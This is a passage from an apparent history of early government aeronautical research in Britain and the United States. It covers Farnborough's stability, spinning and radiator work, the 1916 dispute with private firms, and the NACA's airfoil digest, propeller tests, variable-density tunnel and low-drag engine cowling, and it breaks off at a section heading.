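Edward Busk, a Cambridge engineering graduate who joined the Factory in 1912, tested these ideas in flight. All-Aero's *Royal Aircraft Factory RE.1* (2025) connects his appointment with the death in 1911 of Lieutenant Ridge, the Factory's assistant superintendent, in what was probably one of the first recorded spins. Busk experimented on the existing B.E.2 biplane, then worked with the designer Geoffrey de Havilland on the R.E.1, which appeared in autumn 1913. The Factory built two, each with a span of 34 feet and a loaded weight of 1,580 pounds. A photograph on Aviadejavu, an aviation history site, shows one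 with four fixed fins on its upper wing for Busk's trials.

The lessons went into the B.E.2c, which was ready a few days before the war began. Nearly two thousand were built, according to All-Aero. Busk died in November 1914 when his B.E.2c caught fire in the air. In May 1915 the education minister, referring to Bairstow, told the House of Commons that British success in the air owed much to research on automatic stability by a man who had gone through an elementary school.

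Private firms built most of these aircraft from drawings they were given. A committee under the judge Clement Bailhache, which examined the Royal Flying Corps in 1916, remarked that the drawings were complete. They let many companies new to the trade build aeroplanes that they could not otherwise have built, according to extracts in Papers Past's *The Air Inquiry*. A firm could make a stable aircraft from the drawings without understanding Bryan's equations. But each set of drawings applied to one aircraft, and a firm that wanted to make its own design stable needed the equations and the measured derivatives.

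### Why a stable aircraft was a poor fighter

The army had asked for stability. It valued this above speed or manoeuvrability because it wanted well-behaved machines for reconnaissance, according to HistoryNet, a history magazine's site. According to History of War's *Royal Aircraft Factory B.E.2c*, reconnaissance was the only military use anyone saw for aeroplanes before 1914, and a stable machine tired the pilot less and left him free to look at the ground.

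The moments that correct for a gust also resist the pilot. If an aeroplane has a restoring moment of *k* for each degree its nose moves from the steady angle, the elevator must supply 5*k* to hold the nose five degrees higher, and twice that if the stability is doubled. A pilot under attack wants to turn quickly, but the B.E.2c tended to return to steady flight. Busk and Bairstow had solved the problem they were given, but air combat then changed what the aircraft had to do.

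Engine power was a problem as well as stability. Bailhache's committee noted that most of the Flying Corps's engines gave no more than 90 horsepower, while the Germans had more powerful ones from the start, notably the Mercedes. It concluded that fighting needed a small, fast machine that was easy to manoeuvre. But it also judged that for many critical months the B.E.2c, with the Factory's own engine, had done work in France that would otherwise have been impossible. No private British firm had an inherently stable design at the time. Stability also remained essential for night flying, and B.E.2c pilots shot down all three airships that fell in flames in September and early October 1916.

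### Reports, wing sections and a compass

The Advisory Committee published its research in a numbered series, the *Reports and Memoranda*, which lasted until the 1970s. The committee's annual report contained an overview of the year's progress and a selection of these papers, according to AERADE's *Advisory Committee for Aeronautics Annual Technical Reports*, part of an archive at Cranfield University.

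Many of the papers began with a request from a designer or an official. The Admiralty's airship designers asked for measurements to help them balance the control surfaces of the R.38 class. Another investigation measured the air pressure along the whole length of a model airship so that engineers could calculate how stiff to make a new airship's nose. The Air Board, which coordinated army and navy aviation from 1916, asked which type of yawmeter (an instrument for measuring sideslip) was the most sensitive and requested a calibration curve. The questions were narrow, but engineers with similar airships or instruments could also use the results.

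The Factory also gave its initials to a series of wing sections. A table of coordinates, in fractions of the chord, defines each one, so a workshop can draw it at any size. A point on the upper surface that is 6 percent of the chord above the baseline, for example, is 12 centimetres above it on a wing with a 2-metre chord. R.A.F. 6, with a nearly flat underside, became common in propeller blades. R.A.F. 15 was a thin section for biplane wings, and laboratories in several countries later used it to compare their tunnels. Designers could pick such a section by number and read its lift and drag from the NPL's curves, though as usual they could not be sure the curves held for full-size wings.

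Some of Farnborough's results reached manufacturers without going through the published series. By February 1917 a Factory collection of data for predicting an aeroplane's performance was circulating among several aircraft firms, nine months before the committee's specialists discussed a version of it. The physiologist Keith Lucas studied how a compass behaves in flight and developed the R.A.F. Mark II, which contractors then made in large numbers, according to a wartime newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand. Unlike the firms that made the compass, aeroplane manufacturers had designs of their own that could lose out to the Factory's.

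### The quarrel of 1916

Private firms objected to a government body that designed aircraft with public money and belonged to the same department that placed the orders. Lord Montagu of Beaulieu argued their case in the House of Lords on 1 August 1916 (Hansard, *HL Deb 01 August 1916 vol 22 cc1005-29*). He complained that the Factory had been meant for research and testing but had drifted into manufacturing. In March it had employed 4,222 people, about half of them on production, which included repairs and spare parts. He expected it to cost about £1 million that year. He added that the navy had refused to support the Factory and had bought the best machines on the open market.

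Montagu also passed on charges of idleness, theft and deceit. One worker had sworn that staff filled half-empty shops with condemned aircraft before a visit by the King. The officials denied it, and Lord Curzon, who chaired the Air Board, protested that he had been given no chance to investigate such stories.

By then an official inquiry had reported. Its members were the head of the Harrods department store, Richard Burbidge; the turbine inventor Charles Parsons; and Frederick Donaldson, who had run the state arsenal at Woolwich. The government published their report on 28 July, with a reply from the Air Board. The Burbidge committee recommended a manager with experience of large factories. It also recommended that the Factory manufacture more, the opposite of what Montagu wanted.

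The figures on production do not support Montagu. The Burbidge report had put building aeroplanes at 35 percent of the Factory's work and experiments at 22 percent. The Air Board corrected the first figure to less than 10 percent and reclassified 35 percent of the work as experimental, which Montagu added to the original 22 percent to get 57 percent for experiments. Curzon said that since the start of the war the Factory had made four engines, 50 aeroplanes in the early months when nobody else could supply them, and a few experimental machines. That was under 2 percent of the total. Montagu himself put the trade's share at about 97.5 percent.

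The firms had a better case when it came to design. Between August 1914 and March 1916 the army's orders for aeroplanes, engines and spares of private design were worth about half as much as its orders for Factory designs. Private companies built nearly all the aircraft, so Montagu was wrong to conclude that two thirds of the orders had gone to the Factory. But the firms lost chances to sell their own designs, and so had less reason to employ good designers such as de Havilland, who had left Farnborough for a private firm in 1914.

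Curzon defended the Factory as a place for experiment, research, drawings and designs, repairs and spares. He said it could set a standard for quality and cost, and give inventors somewhere to build and try a machine. Mass production would anger the trade, and Farnborough had no room for it. He added that the principal manufacturers had met the Air Board and complained less about unfair competition than about a shortage of skilled labour. That is weak evidence, because the government was their main customer and few would have wanted to offend it.

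O'Gorman moved to the War Office as a scientific adviser, and Henry Fowler took over in September 1916. In April 1917 an MP told the Commons that the Factory had "got a very bad name in this House" and did not altogether deserve it (Hansard, *HC Deb 26 April 1917 vol 92 cc2674-704*, 1917). It became the Royal Aircraft Establishment in June 1918. The immediate reason was that the new Royal Air Force shared the Factory's initials, but the Science Museum Group's *Farnborough Archive* also describes a shift from production to research and development at this time. Farnborough continued to build a few aircraft until the war ended.

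### From rival to examiner

After the war, Farnborough's funding fell to about a fifth of its 1918 level, according to Rood. Its staff fell from 5,052 in 1917/18 to 1,380 in 1920, the year the Aeronautical Research Committee replaced the Advisory Committee. In 1924 the Halahan Committee, which the government had asked to find further savings, defined the RAE as a full-scale laboratory for the Air Ministry. Its duties included investigating failures and liaising with contractors on their research.

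The RAE also had to check the stresses in new types of aircraft, approve their designs for strength and recommend whether they should receive certificates of airworthiness. The firms no longer faced a state competitor, but they now depended on the RAE's judgement. This gave them a strong reason to learn its calculation methods, whether or not they found its research useful.

Farnborough also made foreign theory easier to use. Hermann Glauert of its aerodynamics department explained Prandtl's wing theory in a 1921 report and published a textbook on wings and propellers in 1926. The RAE tested the theory on a full-size Bristol Fighter with wings of three different aspect ratios and published the results in the *Reports and Memoranda*. British designers could then learn the conversion described earlier from a book in English and compare it with measurements on a real aircraft.

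### Spinning

Spins had become a serious danger by 1924. In a spin the wing has stalled, and the aircraft turns as it falls. The dropping side of the wing meets the air at a larger angle. On an unstalled wing the larger angle would increase lift on that side and stop the roll, but on a stalled wing it can reduce lift, so that side keeps dropping. Pilots could usually recover with the controls, but some aircraft did not respond to them after a long spin.

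After what S. B. Gates and L. W. Bryant call "alarming accidents" in *The Spinning of Aeroplanes*, officials asked the Research Committee's stability panel to study spinning. The panel gave the task to Gates and Bryant, who drew on both flight and wind-tunnel evidence. A fuller version of their paper appeared as *Reports and Memoranda* No. 1001, and Irving and Stephens summarized later progress in *Safety in Spinning* (1932).

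In the 1930s the RAE also dropped models into a vertical tunnel, where air blows upwards about as fast as the model falls. The model must have the right mass as well as the right shape. At one twentieth of full size, and in air of the same density, it needs one eight-thousandth of the aircraft's weight, so a model of a 1,600 kg aircraft weighs 200 grams. It falls about 4.5 times more slowly than the aircraft and turns 4.5 times faster. Its Reynolds number is only about one ninetieth of the aircraft's, so a model's recovery from a spin does not prove that the aircraft will recover.

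Manufacturers, through the Society of British Aircraft Constructors, asked whether the committee's spinning panel could give designers a short set of rules for making an aircraft safe. The panel responded with H. B. Irving's report *A Simplified Explanation of the Spin* (summarized in Irving, 1933), which was "the nearest approach that the Panel feels justified in making". After nine years of research, the firms got an explanation with cautious guidance. The panel evidently did not trust its results enough to issue firm rules, which would have been easier to use but could have killed pilots if they were wrong.

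### A radiator that produced thrust

Research on engine cooling gave designers a more definite answer. According to Rood, the RAE opened a wind tunnel in April 1935 partly for this work. It had a test section 24 feet across, a 30-foot mahogany fan and a top speed of 120 mph. It could hold a full-size aircraft or a running engine, and ducts carried away the exhaust.

A radiator in the open airstream causes a lot of drag. F. W. Meredith of the RAE showed in a 1936 report that a well-designed duct could offset much of this drag. The duct widens ahead of the radiator, so the air slows and its pressure rises. The radiator heats this compressed air, which then speeds up through a narrowing exit. If the air leaves faster than it entered, it pushes the aircraft forward.

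The possible gain depends strongly on speed. In an ideal duct, the fraction of the heat that can become mechanical energy is approximately

V²/(2c_pT)

where c_p is the heat capacity of air, about 1,005 joules per kilogram per degree, and T is the outside temperature above absolute zero. At 15°C this is about 1 percent at 270 km/h and nearly 4 percent at 540 km/h. A radiator that gives off 400 kilowatts could thus return at most about 4 kilowatts at the lower speed and 15 at the higher. Friction in the duct and radiator reduces both figures, but Meredith concluded that the power spent on cooling should fall to zero at a practicable speed, beyond which the system would help to propel the aircraft.

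The first Spitfire, which flew on 5 March 1936, had an early radiator of this type, so its maker, Supermarine, must have known the idea by about the time the report appeared, and probably earlier. The Hawker Hurricane used it too, and the American P-51 Mustang later gained even more from it. Unlike the drawings of the B.E.2c, Meredith's analysis left each firm free to design its own aircraft.

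## The NACA's borrowed data, propeller tests and variable-density tunnel, 1915 to 1929

The United States had no national aeronautical laboratory when war began in Europe in 1914. Congress created the NACA on 3 March 1915, through a rider to a naval spending bill, and gave it $5,000 for its first year. The NACA was a panel of unpaid members, like the British Advisory Committee on which it was modeled. Seven of its members came from government bodies and up to five from outside. The act directed it to study the problems of flight "with a view to their practical solution" but provided no laboratory. According to Hansen, the lack of a laboratory eased President Wilson's fear that having one would endanger American neutrality.

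Until its own laboratory at Langley opened in June 1920, the NACA could only sponsor tests elsewhere or collect others' published results. It supported propeller tests at Stanford and airfoil tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1918 the airfoil tests had led to the largest group of related airfoils yet developed in America. In June 1919 the NACA opened an office in Paris to gather, translate and summarize European reports.

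### More than 200 airfoils in one report

The NACA used this material in Report 93, a digest of test results for more than 200 airfoils from American and European laboratories. It appeared in the *Sixth Annual Report of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics* (1921), which anyone could buy for $1.50. The digest showed the shape of each airfoil beside its performance curves, and four index charts sorted the airfoils by their aerodynamic and structural properties.

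One chart, for designers of fast aircraft, plotted each airfoil's minimum drag against its lift-to-drag ratio at a quarter of its maximum lift. A quarter makes sense because the lift coefficient needed to carry a given weight falls with the square of the speed, so an aircraft flying at twice its landing speed needs only a quarter of the maximum. A designer could find a promising point on the chart, then turn to the drawing and curves for that airfoil.

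The digest was easy to use, but Hansen judges many of its plots "totally unreasonable". He blames a lack of understanding among both the NACA staff who interpreted the results and the people who ran the original tests. Neither group really knew how an airfoil's shape affected its performance, so they had little basis for noticing implausible curves.

Combining the data also hid some of the differences between the tests. *Aerodynamic characteristics of aerofoils II*, the NACA's continuation of the digest, converted results that laboratories had expressed in different ways to one system of coefficients. This helped designers read the curves, but it could not correct for differences in model size, air speed or tunnel. If one laboratory had tested an airfoil at a Reynolds number of 100,000 and another had tested a rival airfoil at 300,000, a uniform chart would make the two look more comparable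 than they were. A later collection from the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, Louden's *Collection of Wind-Tunnel Data on Commonly Used Wing Sections*, also corrected for the effect of the tunnel walls where necessary.

Some designers did well with much less. Colonel Virginius Clark of the US Army drew one of the most popular airfoils of the 1920s, the Clark Y, by placing the thickness distribution of a Göttingen airfoil above a flat underside. He made the underside flat so that workshops could lay a protractor on it when making and maintaining propellers. Grover Loening took the upper surface of R.A.F. 15 for his seaplane and drew his own curve underneath. The wing was so good that he refused to have it tested, in case other manufacturers copied it.

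### Forty-eight propellers

The propeller tests at Stanford avoided the digest's main weakness because the same two people tested every model in the same tunnel. William Durand, then the NACA's chairman, and his colleague Everett Lesley set up the laboratory in the winter of 1916–17. Durand wrote in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* that its first purpose was to find design factors from models spread fairly evenly over the range of practical propellers, and its second was to provide results to compare with those of full-size propellers in flight.

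The first 48 models combined a small number of choices:

- The outline of the blade was either straight or curved like a sabre.
- The average width of the blade was either 15 or 20 percent of the propeller's radius.
- The driving face, which pushes on the air, was either flat or concave.
- Each of the eight resulting families had six members, which differed only in pitch or in how the pitch varied along the blade. Pitch is the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it moved like a screw through wood.

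This arrangement let Durand and Lesley compare, for example, two propellers that differed only in width, and then check whether width had the same effect at another pitch. With only two widths, they could not tell whether performance changed evenly from one to the other. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* added 16 more forms and one model with variable pitch. Durand and Lesley eventually had results for 80 models.

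Each model was 3 feet across and turned in an airstream 5.5 feet in diameter. Durand and Lesley usually kept the wind at about 30 or 40 miles per hour and varied the propeller's speed. The shaft could slide lengthwise, so the propeller pulled on a lever and they could measure that pull with a scale beam.

To measure torque, the researchers put a coiled spring in the shaft of the driving motor, with a disk on either side. Each disk carried an electrical contact that passed under a brush once per turn. When both contacts met their brushes at the same moment, the operator heard a click in a telephone receiver. Torque twisted the spring and stopped the clicks, and the operator moved one brush around until the clicks returned. The angle of that movement gave the twist in the spring, and therefore the torque.

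### Choosing a propeller from a curve

The angle at which a propeller blade meets the air depends on how fast the aircraft moves forward and how fast the blade sweeps round. For a propeller of diameter D, making n turns per second at a flying speed V, the ratio V/nD fixes that angle at every point on a blade of given shape. Two propellers of the same shape and the same V/nD therefore have the same power coefficient and efficiency, apart from scale effect and compressibility:

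C_P = P/(ρn³D⁵)

η = TV/P

Here T is the propeller's thrust and P is the engine power it absorbs. Plotting C_P and η against V/nD gives two curves that describe the propeller at any size.

Durand and Lesley calculated that one of their model propellers had a power coefficient of 0.083 and an efficiency of 0.66 at a V/nD of 0.5. A 2.5-metre propeller of that shape, making 20 turns per second at a flying speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), would absorb about 79 kilowatts (107 horsepower), turn about 52 kilowatts of this into useful work, and produce a thrust of about 2,100 newtons.

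Designers usually have the opposite problem, since they know the engine and the intended speed but not the diameter. They can remove the diameter by dividing the power coefficient by the fifth power of V/nD:

C_P/(V/nD)⁵ = Pn²/(ρV⁵)

Everything on the right side is known, and in this example it comes to 2.66. The designer finds the point on each propeller's curve where the left side has the same value, reads V/nD there and calculates the diameter from it. The best choice is the propeller with the highest efficiency, as long as it fits on the aircraft and its tips do not move too fast.

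### How well blade theory matched the tests

A reliable theory would have let designers calculate the performance of propellers that nobody had tested. Engineers had a simple theory that treats each short piece of a blade as a small wing, finds its lift and drag from airfoil data, and adds up the contributions to thrust and torque. In *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, Durand and Lesley checked this theory against test results for all 80 models.

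Durand and Lesley took sections at five points along each blade. Many models shared sections, so 48 shapes were enough, and the California Institute of Technology tested an airfoil of each. They deliberately left out several uncertain corrections, including those for aspect ratio and for the acceleration of the air before it reaches the propeller. They hoped the simplified theory would be wrong in a consistent way, so one rule could correct it.

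Durand and Lesley concluded that the simple theory did not match the tests consistently enough for anything beyond rough estimates and comparisons. Of 300 calculated power coefficients in the normal working range, 153 were below the test value and 147 above it, with an average difference of 7.6 percent. Only 44 were within 2 percent. The calculated efficiencies differed from the measured ones by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

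The calculated power was usually too low for narrow blades, which had about the same aspect ratio as the test airfoils, and generally too high for wide blades. This suggests that the missing corrections mattered. The airfoil data may also have been partly at fault. The airfoils had a chord of 3 inches and were tested at 44 feet per second, a Reynolds number of only about 70,000, and the flow over the thick ones was often unsteady. Because the comparison combined a simplified theory with doubtful data, the poor match does not show which was more at fault.

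Durand and Lesley also checked the model tests against full-size propellers. In *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, they measured five propellers on an aeroplane and compared them with models of similar shape. Other researchers could use the test results to study propeller theory. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* finds that the speed a propeller gives to the air behind it varies linearly with the speed of its tips over the range used in flight.

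### Why the NACA compressed the air

The NACA's engineers at Langley had so little experience of wind tunnels that they first built a one-fifth-scale copy of an NPL tunnel to practise on. Their full version, completed in 1920, was 5 feet across. They soon found that they could not apply its results to full-size aircraft. Their models were about one twentieth of full size, which made the Reynolds number too low by about the same factor, and the usual rule for correcting the results was unreliable.

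In 1921 Max Munk proposed a solution, which was to put a whole wind tunnel in a sealed vessel and compress the air to as much as 20 atmospheres. Munk had been one of Prandtl's most gifted students at Göttingen, and by his own account Prandtl had asked Jerome Hunsaker of the US Navy about a job for him. President Wilson had to sign two orders, one to let a former enemy into the country and another to let him work for the government. Langley's chief physicist objected to the proposed tunnel, arguing that flight tests could provide data at high Reynolds numbers without such expensive equipment, but the NACA's executive committee approved it in March 1921.

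The idea works because compressing air raises its density but hardly changes its viscosity. At a given temperature, 20 times the pressure gives 20 times the density. Compressed air also has more molecules to carry momentum from one layer of the flow to the next, but each travels a shorter distance before it hits another, so the two effects on viscosity nearly cancel. In the formula Re = ρVd/μ, only ρ increases, so the Reynolds number rises 20-fold.

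Eastman Jacobs, who later ran the tunnel, measured six propeller sections at both pressures. The summary of his paper, *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel*, gives the Reynolds numbers as about 170,000 and 3,700,000, though the exact values varied from run to run. For one model with a 5-inch chord, they were 176,500 at 1 atmosphere and 3,540,000 at 20, almost exactly 20 times as high, with the air moving at roughly 80 km/h in both runs. The higher figure exceeds the 2.7 million of the full-size wing in the first example.

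Compression also needed far less power than the alternatives. The power of an airstream is proportional to its density, its cross-sectional area and the cube of its speed. Raising the Reynolds number 20-fold through density takes 20 times the power. Making the tunnel and model 20 times larger in every dimension takes 400 times the power. Raising the speed 20-fold would take 8,000 times the power, and compressibility would spoil the results.

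The main drawback of high pressure was the larger force on the model. Jacobs's thinnest section could lift at most about 2.5 kg at 1 atmosphere and about 56 kg at 20. The models and their supports had to keep their shape under that load, and the tunnel's standard models were made of duralumin, a strong aluminium alloy.

### Margoulis and the question of priority

Wladimir Margoulis, a Russian-born engineer who had worked with Joukowski, published a similar idea before Munk did. In November 1920 he proposed using carbon dioxide instead of air in a closed-circuit tunnel, in a paper in a French scientific journal. At the same pressure, carbon dioxide is about 1.5 times as dense as air and about a fifth less viscous, so changing the gas alone nearly doubles the Reynolds number. The NACA issued an English translation of his paper in April 1921 and Munk's paper in June.

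Munk had, however, designed a tunnel for the Zeppelin company before 1920 that would have run at 100 atmospheres, but it was never built. His design therefore probably came first, although Margoulis published before him. Who had the idea first became a matter of national pride when Britain planned a compressed-air tunnel. In 1932 H. E. Wimperis of the Royal Aeronautical Society claimed that British engineers had developed the idea from Margoulis's paper before they heard of Munk's design. Walter Diehl of the US Navy thought this was sour grapes. Neither claim affects the importance of the Langley tunnel, which the National Park Service's *Variable Density Tunnel* calls the first pressurized wind tunnel in the world.

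### A test at 20 atmospheres

The Newport News shipyard sent the tank for the variable-density tunnel to Langley by rail in February 1922. The tank was about 15 feet across. A fan inside it drove air past the model and back through a ring-shaped passage around the test section. Hansen dates the tunnel's first operation to October 1922.

The standard model was a rectangular wing with a span of 30 inches and a chord of 5 inches. The staff hung it from the balance on thin wires and connected it to a vertical bar downstream. They then closed the tank and pumped in air until the pressure reached about 20 atmospheres. Moving the bar up or down changed the model's angle, so they could take readings at a dozen or so angles without opening the tank. They measured the drag of the wires and fittings in a separate test under the same conditions and subtracted it from the result.

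*Model Tests with a Systematic Series of 27 Wing Sections*, by Munk and Elton Miller of Langley, describes the first series of airfoils tested in the tunnel. In 1922 Munk had published a theory of thin airfoils that replaced the section with its curved mean line. With it he could calculate how quickly lift grows with angle of attack and how strongly a wing tends to pitch, but not its drag or its maximum lift. He and Miller used the tunnel to measure the properties that the theory could not predict.

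Munk and Miller also used the theory to choose which shapes to test. On many cambered airfoils the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts, moves along the chord as the angle of attack changes. This twists the wing and upsets the aircraft's balance. They chose mean lines that would, in theory, keep this point about a quarter of the way back. They started with three symmetrical sections of different thickness, then bent them to follow one mean line, a version with twice the camber, a second mean line, and combinations of the two. Since the centre of pressure hardly moved on any of the 27 airfoils, designers could compare them on drag and maximum lift alone.

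Good airfoils in the series had a small camber, a slight S-shape and a thickness of 8 to 12 percent of the chord. The thickest of the three symmetrical sections reached a maximum lift coefficient of about 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the thinnest. A steady centre of pressure generally came with a lower maximum lift. Munk and Miller also drew Prandtl's curve of induced drag on each diagram, so a designer could see at once how much of the drag came from the span of the wing and how much from the airfoil.

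The minimum drag was much lower than in ordinary tunnels, though the maximum lift was not always higher. When the staff ran the tunnel at 1 atmosphere, it gave results similar to those from other laboratories. This suggested that the higher Reynolds number, rather than a peculiarity of the tank, explained most of the difference at 20 atmospheres. However, Munk and Miller did not correct for the tunnel walls, even though the model's span was half the width of the airstream.

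### The wrong choice at 1 atmosphere

Jacobs's propeller sections show what the low Reynolds numbers of earlier tunnels could do to a designer's choice. All six had flat undersides and the same basic shape, and differed only in thickness. The figures for four of them are:

| Thickness (percent of chord) | Maximum C_L at 1 atmosphere | Maximum C_L at 20 atmospheres | Minimum C_D at 1 atmosphere | Minimum C_D at 20 atmospheres |
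|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 12 | 1.34 | 1.49 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| 20 | 1.46 | 1.18 | 0.050 | 0.028 |

A designer who wanted the most lift and had only the tests at 1 atmosphere would choose the section with a thickness of 20 percent. At the higher Reynolds number, that section has 19 percent less lift than at 1 atmosphere, while the 12 percent section has more. The wing would need almost a quarter more area to land at the intended speed. When the thickest section stalled at 1 atmosphere, its lift fell by half between one test angle and the next, but at 20 atmospheres it declined gently.

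The drag figures would have led the same designer towards thin sections. Drag at 1 atmosphere was a third higher than at 20 atmospheres for the 12 percent section, and nearly twice as high for the 20 percent section. The thinnest section's drag changed little, although Jacobs warned that its very low value might be an error because he had mounted that section differently. These results fit the earlier account of why small tunnels had favoured thin wings.

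### Munk's departure

Munk made more trustworthy data possible, but designers found his own writing hard to use. George Lewis, the NACA's director of research, said that the average aeronautical engineer could not appreciate Munk's papers because the papers required so much mathematics and physics. Joseph Ames, a physicist who chaired the executive committee, called the general discussion in one draft excellent but its style impossible. The NACA still published more than 40 of Munk's papers in six years.

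By 1926 Munk was in charge of aerodynamics at Langley. He and Fred Weick, who ran the propeller tunnel, disagreed about how to define the coefficients for propeller blade sections. Munk wanted them to follow the same logic as the coefficients for wings, while Weick wanted ones that designers could apply more easily. Munk told Weick that nobody else would dare to object if the two of them agreed, and that they should agree on Munk's version, and Weick said yes but kept using his own.

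Munk's manner caused more trouble than his mathematics did. He treated the staff like graduate students and made some of them attend his seminar. Early in 1927 all the section heads in his division resigned in protest, including Miller, his co-author on the report on the 27 airfoils. Langley's engineer-in-charge tried to make Munk an adviser, and Lewis asked him to return to Washington. Munk refused both and left the NACA. The section heads then came back. Hansen sees a clash between German academic habits and an American engineering laboratory, and adds that Munk had arrived at a time of strong hostility to foreigners, especially Germans.

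The airfoil research continued without him, but in August 1927 a broken light bulb started a fire and explosion in the variable-density tunnel. The NACA rebuilt it with solid walls around the test section and a variable-speed motor. Jacobs and Abbott described the new design in *The N. A. C. A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel* and gave the formulas designers needed to predict a whole wing's performance from the airfoil data. Von Doenhoff and Abbott later noted in *The Langley Two-Dimensional Low-Turbulence Pressure Tunnel* that the variable-density tunnel's air remained quite turbulent. Even so, by August 1929 Jacobs's team had used the tunnel to develop a new family of airfoils, which the NACA identified by four-digit numbers.

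## The engine cowling and the terms on which industry got results, 1926 to 1939

Langley's best-known result of the 1920s began with a request from aircraft builders and buyers. They wanted to know how much of an air-cooled engine a metal cover, or cowling, could enclose before the engine overheated.

### Cylinders in the wind

By the mid-1920s the US Navy preferred air-cooled engines, because rough landings on aircraft carriers gave liquid-cooled engines loose joints, leaks and cracked radiators. In an air-cooled radial engine, the cylinders stand out from a central crankcase like the spokes of a wheel, and metal fins pass their heat to the air. The finned cylinders also cause a lot of drag. Designers had covered the crankcase and the inner ends of the cylinders but left the outer ends exposed, because they expected a fully covered engine to overheat.

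Someone raised the problem on 24 May 1926, at the NACA's first conference for aircraft manufacturers, but nobody recorded who. In *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, Hansen suggests it was the engine builder Charles Lawrance or, more probably, Captain Holden Richardson, who designed flying boats for the navy. A week later the head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics formally asked for help with the cowling of one of its fighters.

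Roland (1985), in *Model Research*, explains that the NACA accepted the navy's request, as it did all military requests, but put off the manufacturers because the wind tunnel it needed was unfinished. The navy soon took back the aircraft it had lent, which halted work on its request. The manufacturers asked again in May 1927, and a month later the NACA approved a separate investigation for them, which produced the famous cowling.

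The Propeller Research Tunnel went into service in 1927 as the largest wind tunnel in the world. Its airstream was 20 feet across and reached 110 miles per hour. Local power stations could not supply the 2,000 horsepower it needed, so the NACA ran it on two diesel engines from navy submarines. Engineers could test a real fuselage in it with the engine running, so the results needed no correction for scale effect.

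### Ten cowlings

Fred Weick, who ran the tunnel, planned ten forms of cowling, ranging from none to one that covered the whole engine. He used parameter variation, which he had learned from the Stanford propeller tests. The NACA sent his plan to the manufacturers and adopted several of their suggestions. Three of the forms were for a fuselage with an open cockpit and seven were for one with a closed cabin. *Drag and Cooling with Various Forms of Cowling for a "Whirlwind" Engine* (Weick, 1928) describes the tests on the cabin fuselage.

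The engine was a 200-horsepower Wright Whirlwind with nine cylinders. The staff measured its temperature at 69 points, 47 of them on the top cylinder. They first ran it uncovered at full throttle in an 80 mph wind, the speed at which it became hottest, and used those temperatures as the standard. If the engine ran too hot with a cowling on, they altered the cowling and tested it again, because a design that reduced drag but overheated the engine would have been useless to a manufacturer.

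Cowling no. 5 covered the crankcase and nearly half of each cylinder, yet the five hottest cylinder heads averaged almost 70°F cooler than on the bare engine. This early result contradicted the general belief about cooling. Covering more of the engine was harder. No. 7 left only the tops of the cylinders exposed, and a piston failed before the staff had cut enough slots in the nose.

Cowling No. 10 enclosed the whole engine. Air entered through a hole in the nose, passed the cylinders and left through a narrow slot around the fuselage. An inner cover directed the air towards the cylinder heads. On the first attempt the engine badly overheated, and a small hole opened in one cylinder head.

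The staff then cut three inches off the back of the hood to widen the slot, and enlarged the nose opening from 24 to 28 inches. The engine's two magnetos, which supplied the sparks, were blocking the air to the cylinders behind them, so the staff cut openings in front of the magnetos. They also moved the slot farther back to give the air a smoother path. Between the cylinders they fitted metal baffles, which turned the air towards the hottest parts. When they took the baffles out for one run, the engine overheated and they had to stop. With improved baffles, the cylinder heads ran at about the same temperature as on the bare engine. The barrels still averaged about 60°F hotter, which Weick considered acceptable.

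### How much drag the cowling saved

Weick gave the drag of the fuselage and engine, without landing gear, at 100 miles per hour:

| Cowling | Drag as first built (lb) | Drag once it cooled properly (lb) |
|---|---|---|
| No. 4: engine uncovered | 125 | 125 |
| No. 5: crankcase and nearly half of each cylinder covered | 119 | 119 |
| No. 7: all but the tops of the cylinders covered | 103 | 111 |
| No. 8: as no. 7, with a rounded cover on the propeller hub | 100 | 106 |
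| No. 10: engine fully enclosed | 64 | about 75 |

The last figure follows from a ratio in Weick's summary, where he wrote that the full cowling reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional one. No. 8 saved 19 pounds once it cooled properly, so no. 10 must have saved about 50. The changes that made no. 10 usable therefore added about 11 pounds of drag.

This ratio compares two savings, so it is easy to misread. Hansen writes that no. 10 reduced drag by a factor of almost three, but the fuselage's drag fell by a factor of two at first and about 1.7 in the final version. Roland reports a 60 percent reduction, which is consistent with these figures only if the baseline is the drag that the engine added. With no engine and a rounded nose, the same fuselage had less than a third of the drag it had with the engine uncovered, so the engine accounted for at least 83 of the 125 pounds.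 The cowling removed up to 60 percent of the engine's drag and about 40 percent of the total.

A cowling that cuts drag by 50 pounds at 100 mph saves about 13 horsepower. At 150 mph the same cowling would save about 45 horsepower, so it mattered most on fast aircraft.

Langley then fitted a no. 10 cowling to a Curtiss Hawk borrowed from the army. The plane's top speed rose 16 percent, from 118 to 137 mph. If the engine delivered the same power, the drag coefficient of the whole aircraft would have fallen by about 36 percent. Weick later said the readings were scattered enough to justify claiming a gain of 20 mph instead of 19, but he did not want people to expect too much.

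The Hawk was also a favourable case. Hansen notes that a Bellanca or a Stinson, two other makes of the time, would have gained much less, because the benefit depended on the shape of the aircraft behind the engine. Each type needed its own cowling, and Weick warned that a designer had to shape it carefully or it would not cool the engine.

### Twenty-five dollars an aircraft

The NACA hurried the results out as a preliminary note in November 1928 so that manufacturers could use them before the programme ended. Weick's *Drag and Cooling with Various Forms of Cowling* gave the formal account of the cabin tests the following year. The NACA also told the press that a manufacturer could fit the cowling as standard equipment for about $25, and that industry could save more than $5 million a year by using it, which was more than the NACA had received from Congress in its entire history.

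The NACA had good reason to make these numbers attractive. The $25 covered only the metal cowling, but each manufacturer also had to adapt the design to its own aircraft and test the cooling. The $5 million was a forecast of what industry might save.

The cowling's first public demonstration came in February 1929, when Frank Hawks flew a Lockheed Air Express from Los Angeles to New York in a record 18 hours and 13 minutes. The cowling had raised the aircraft's top speed from 157 to 177 mph, and Lockheed telegraphed the NACA that the record would have been impossible without it. The NACA won the Collier Trophy, the main American prize in aviation, for 1929.

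### Twenty-one places for an engine

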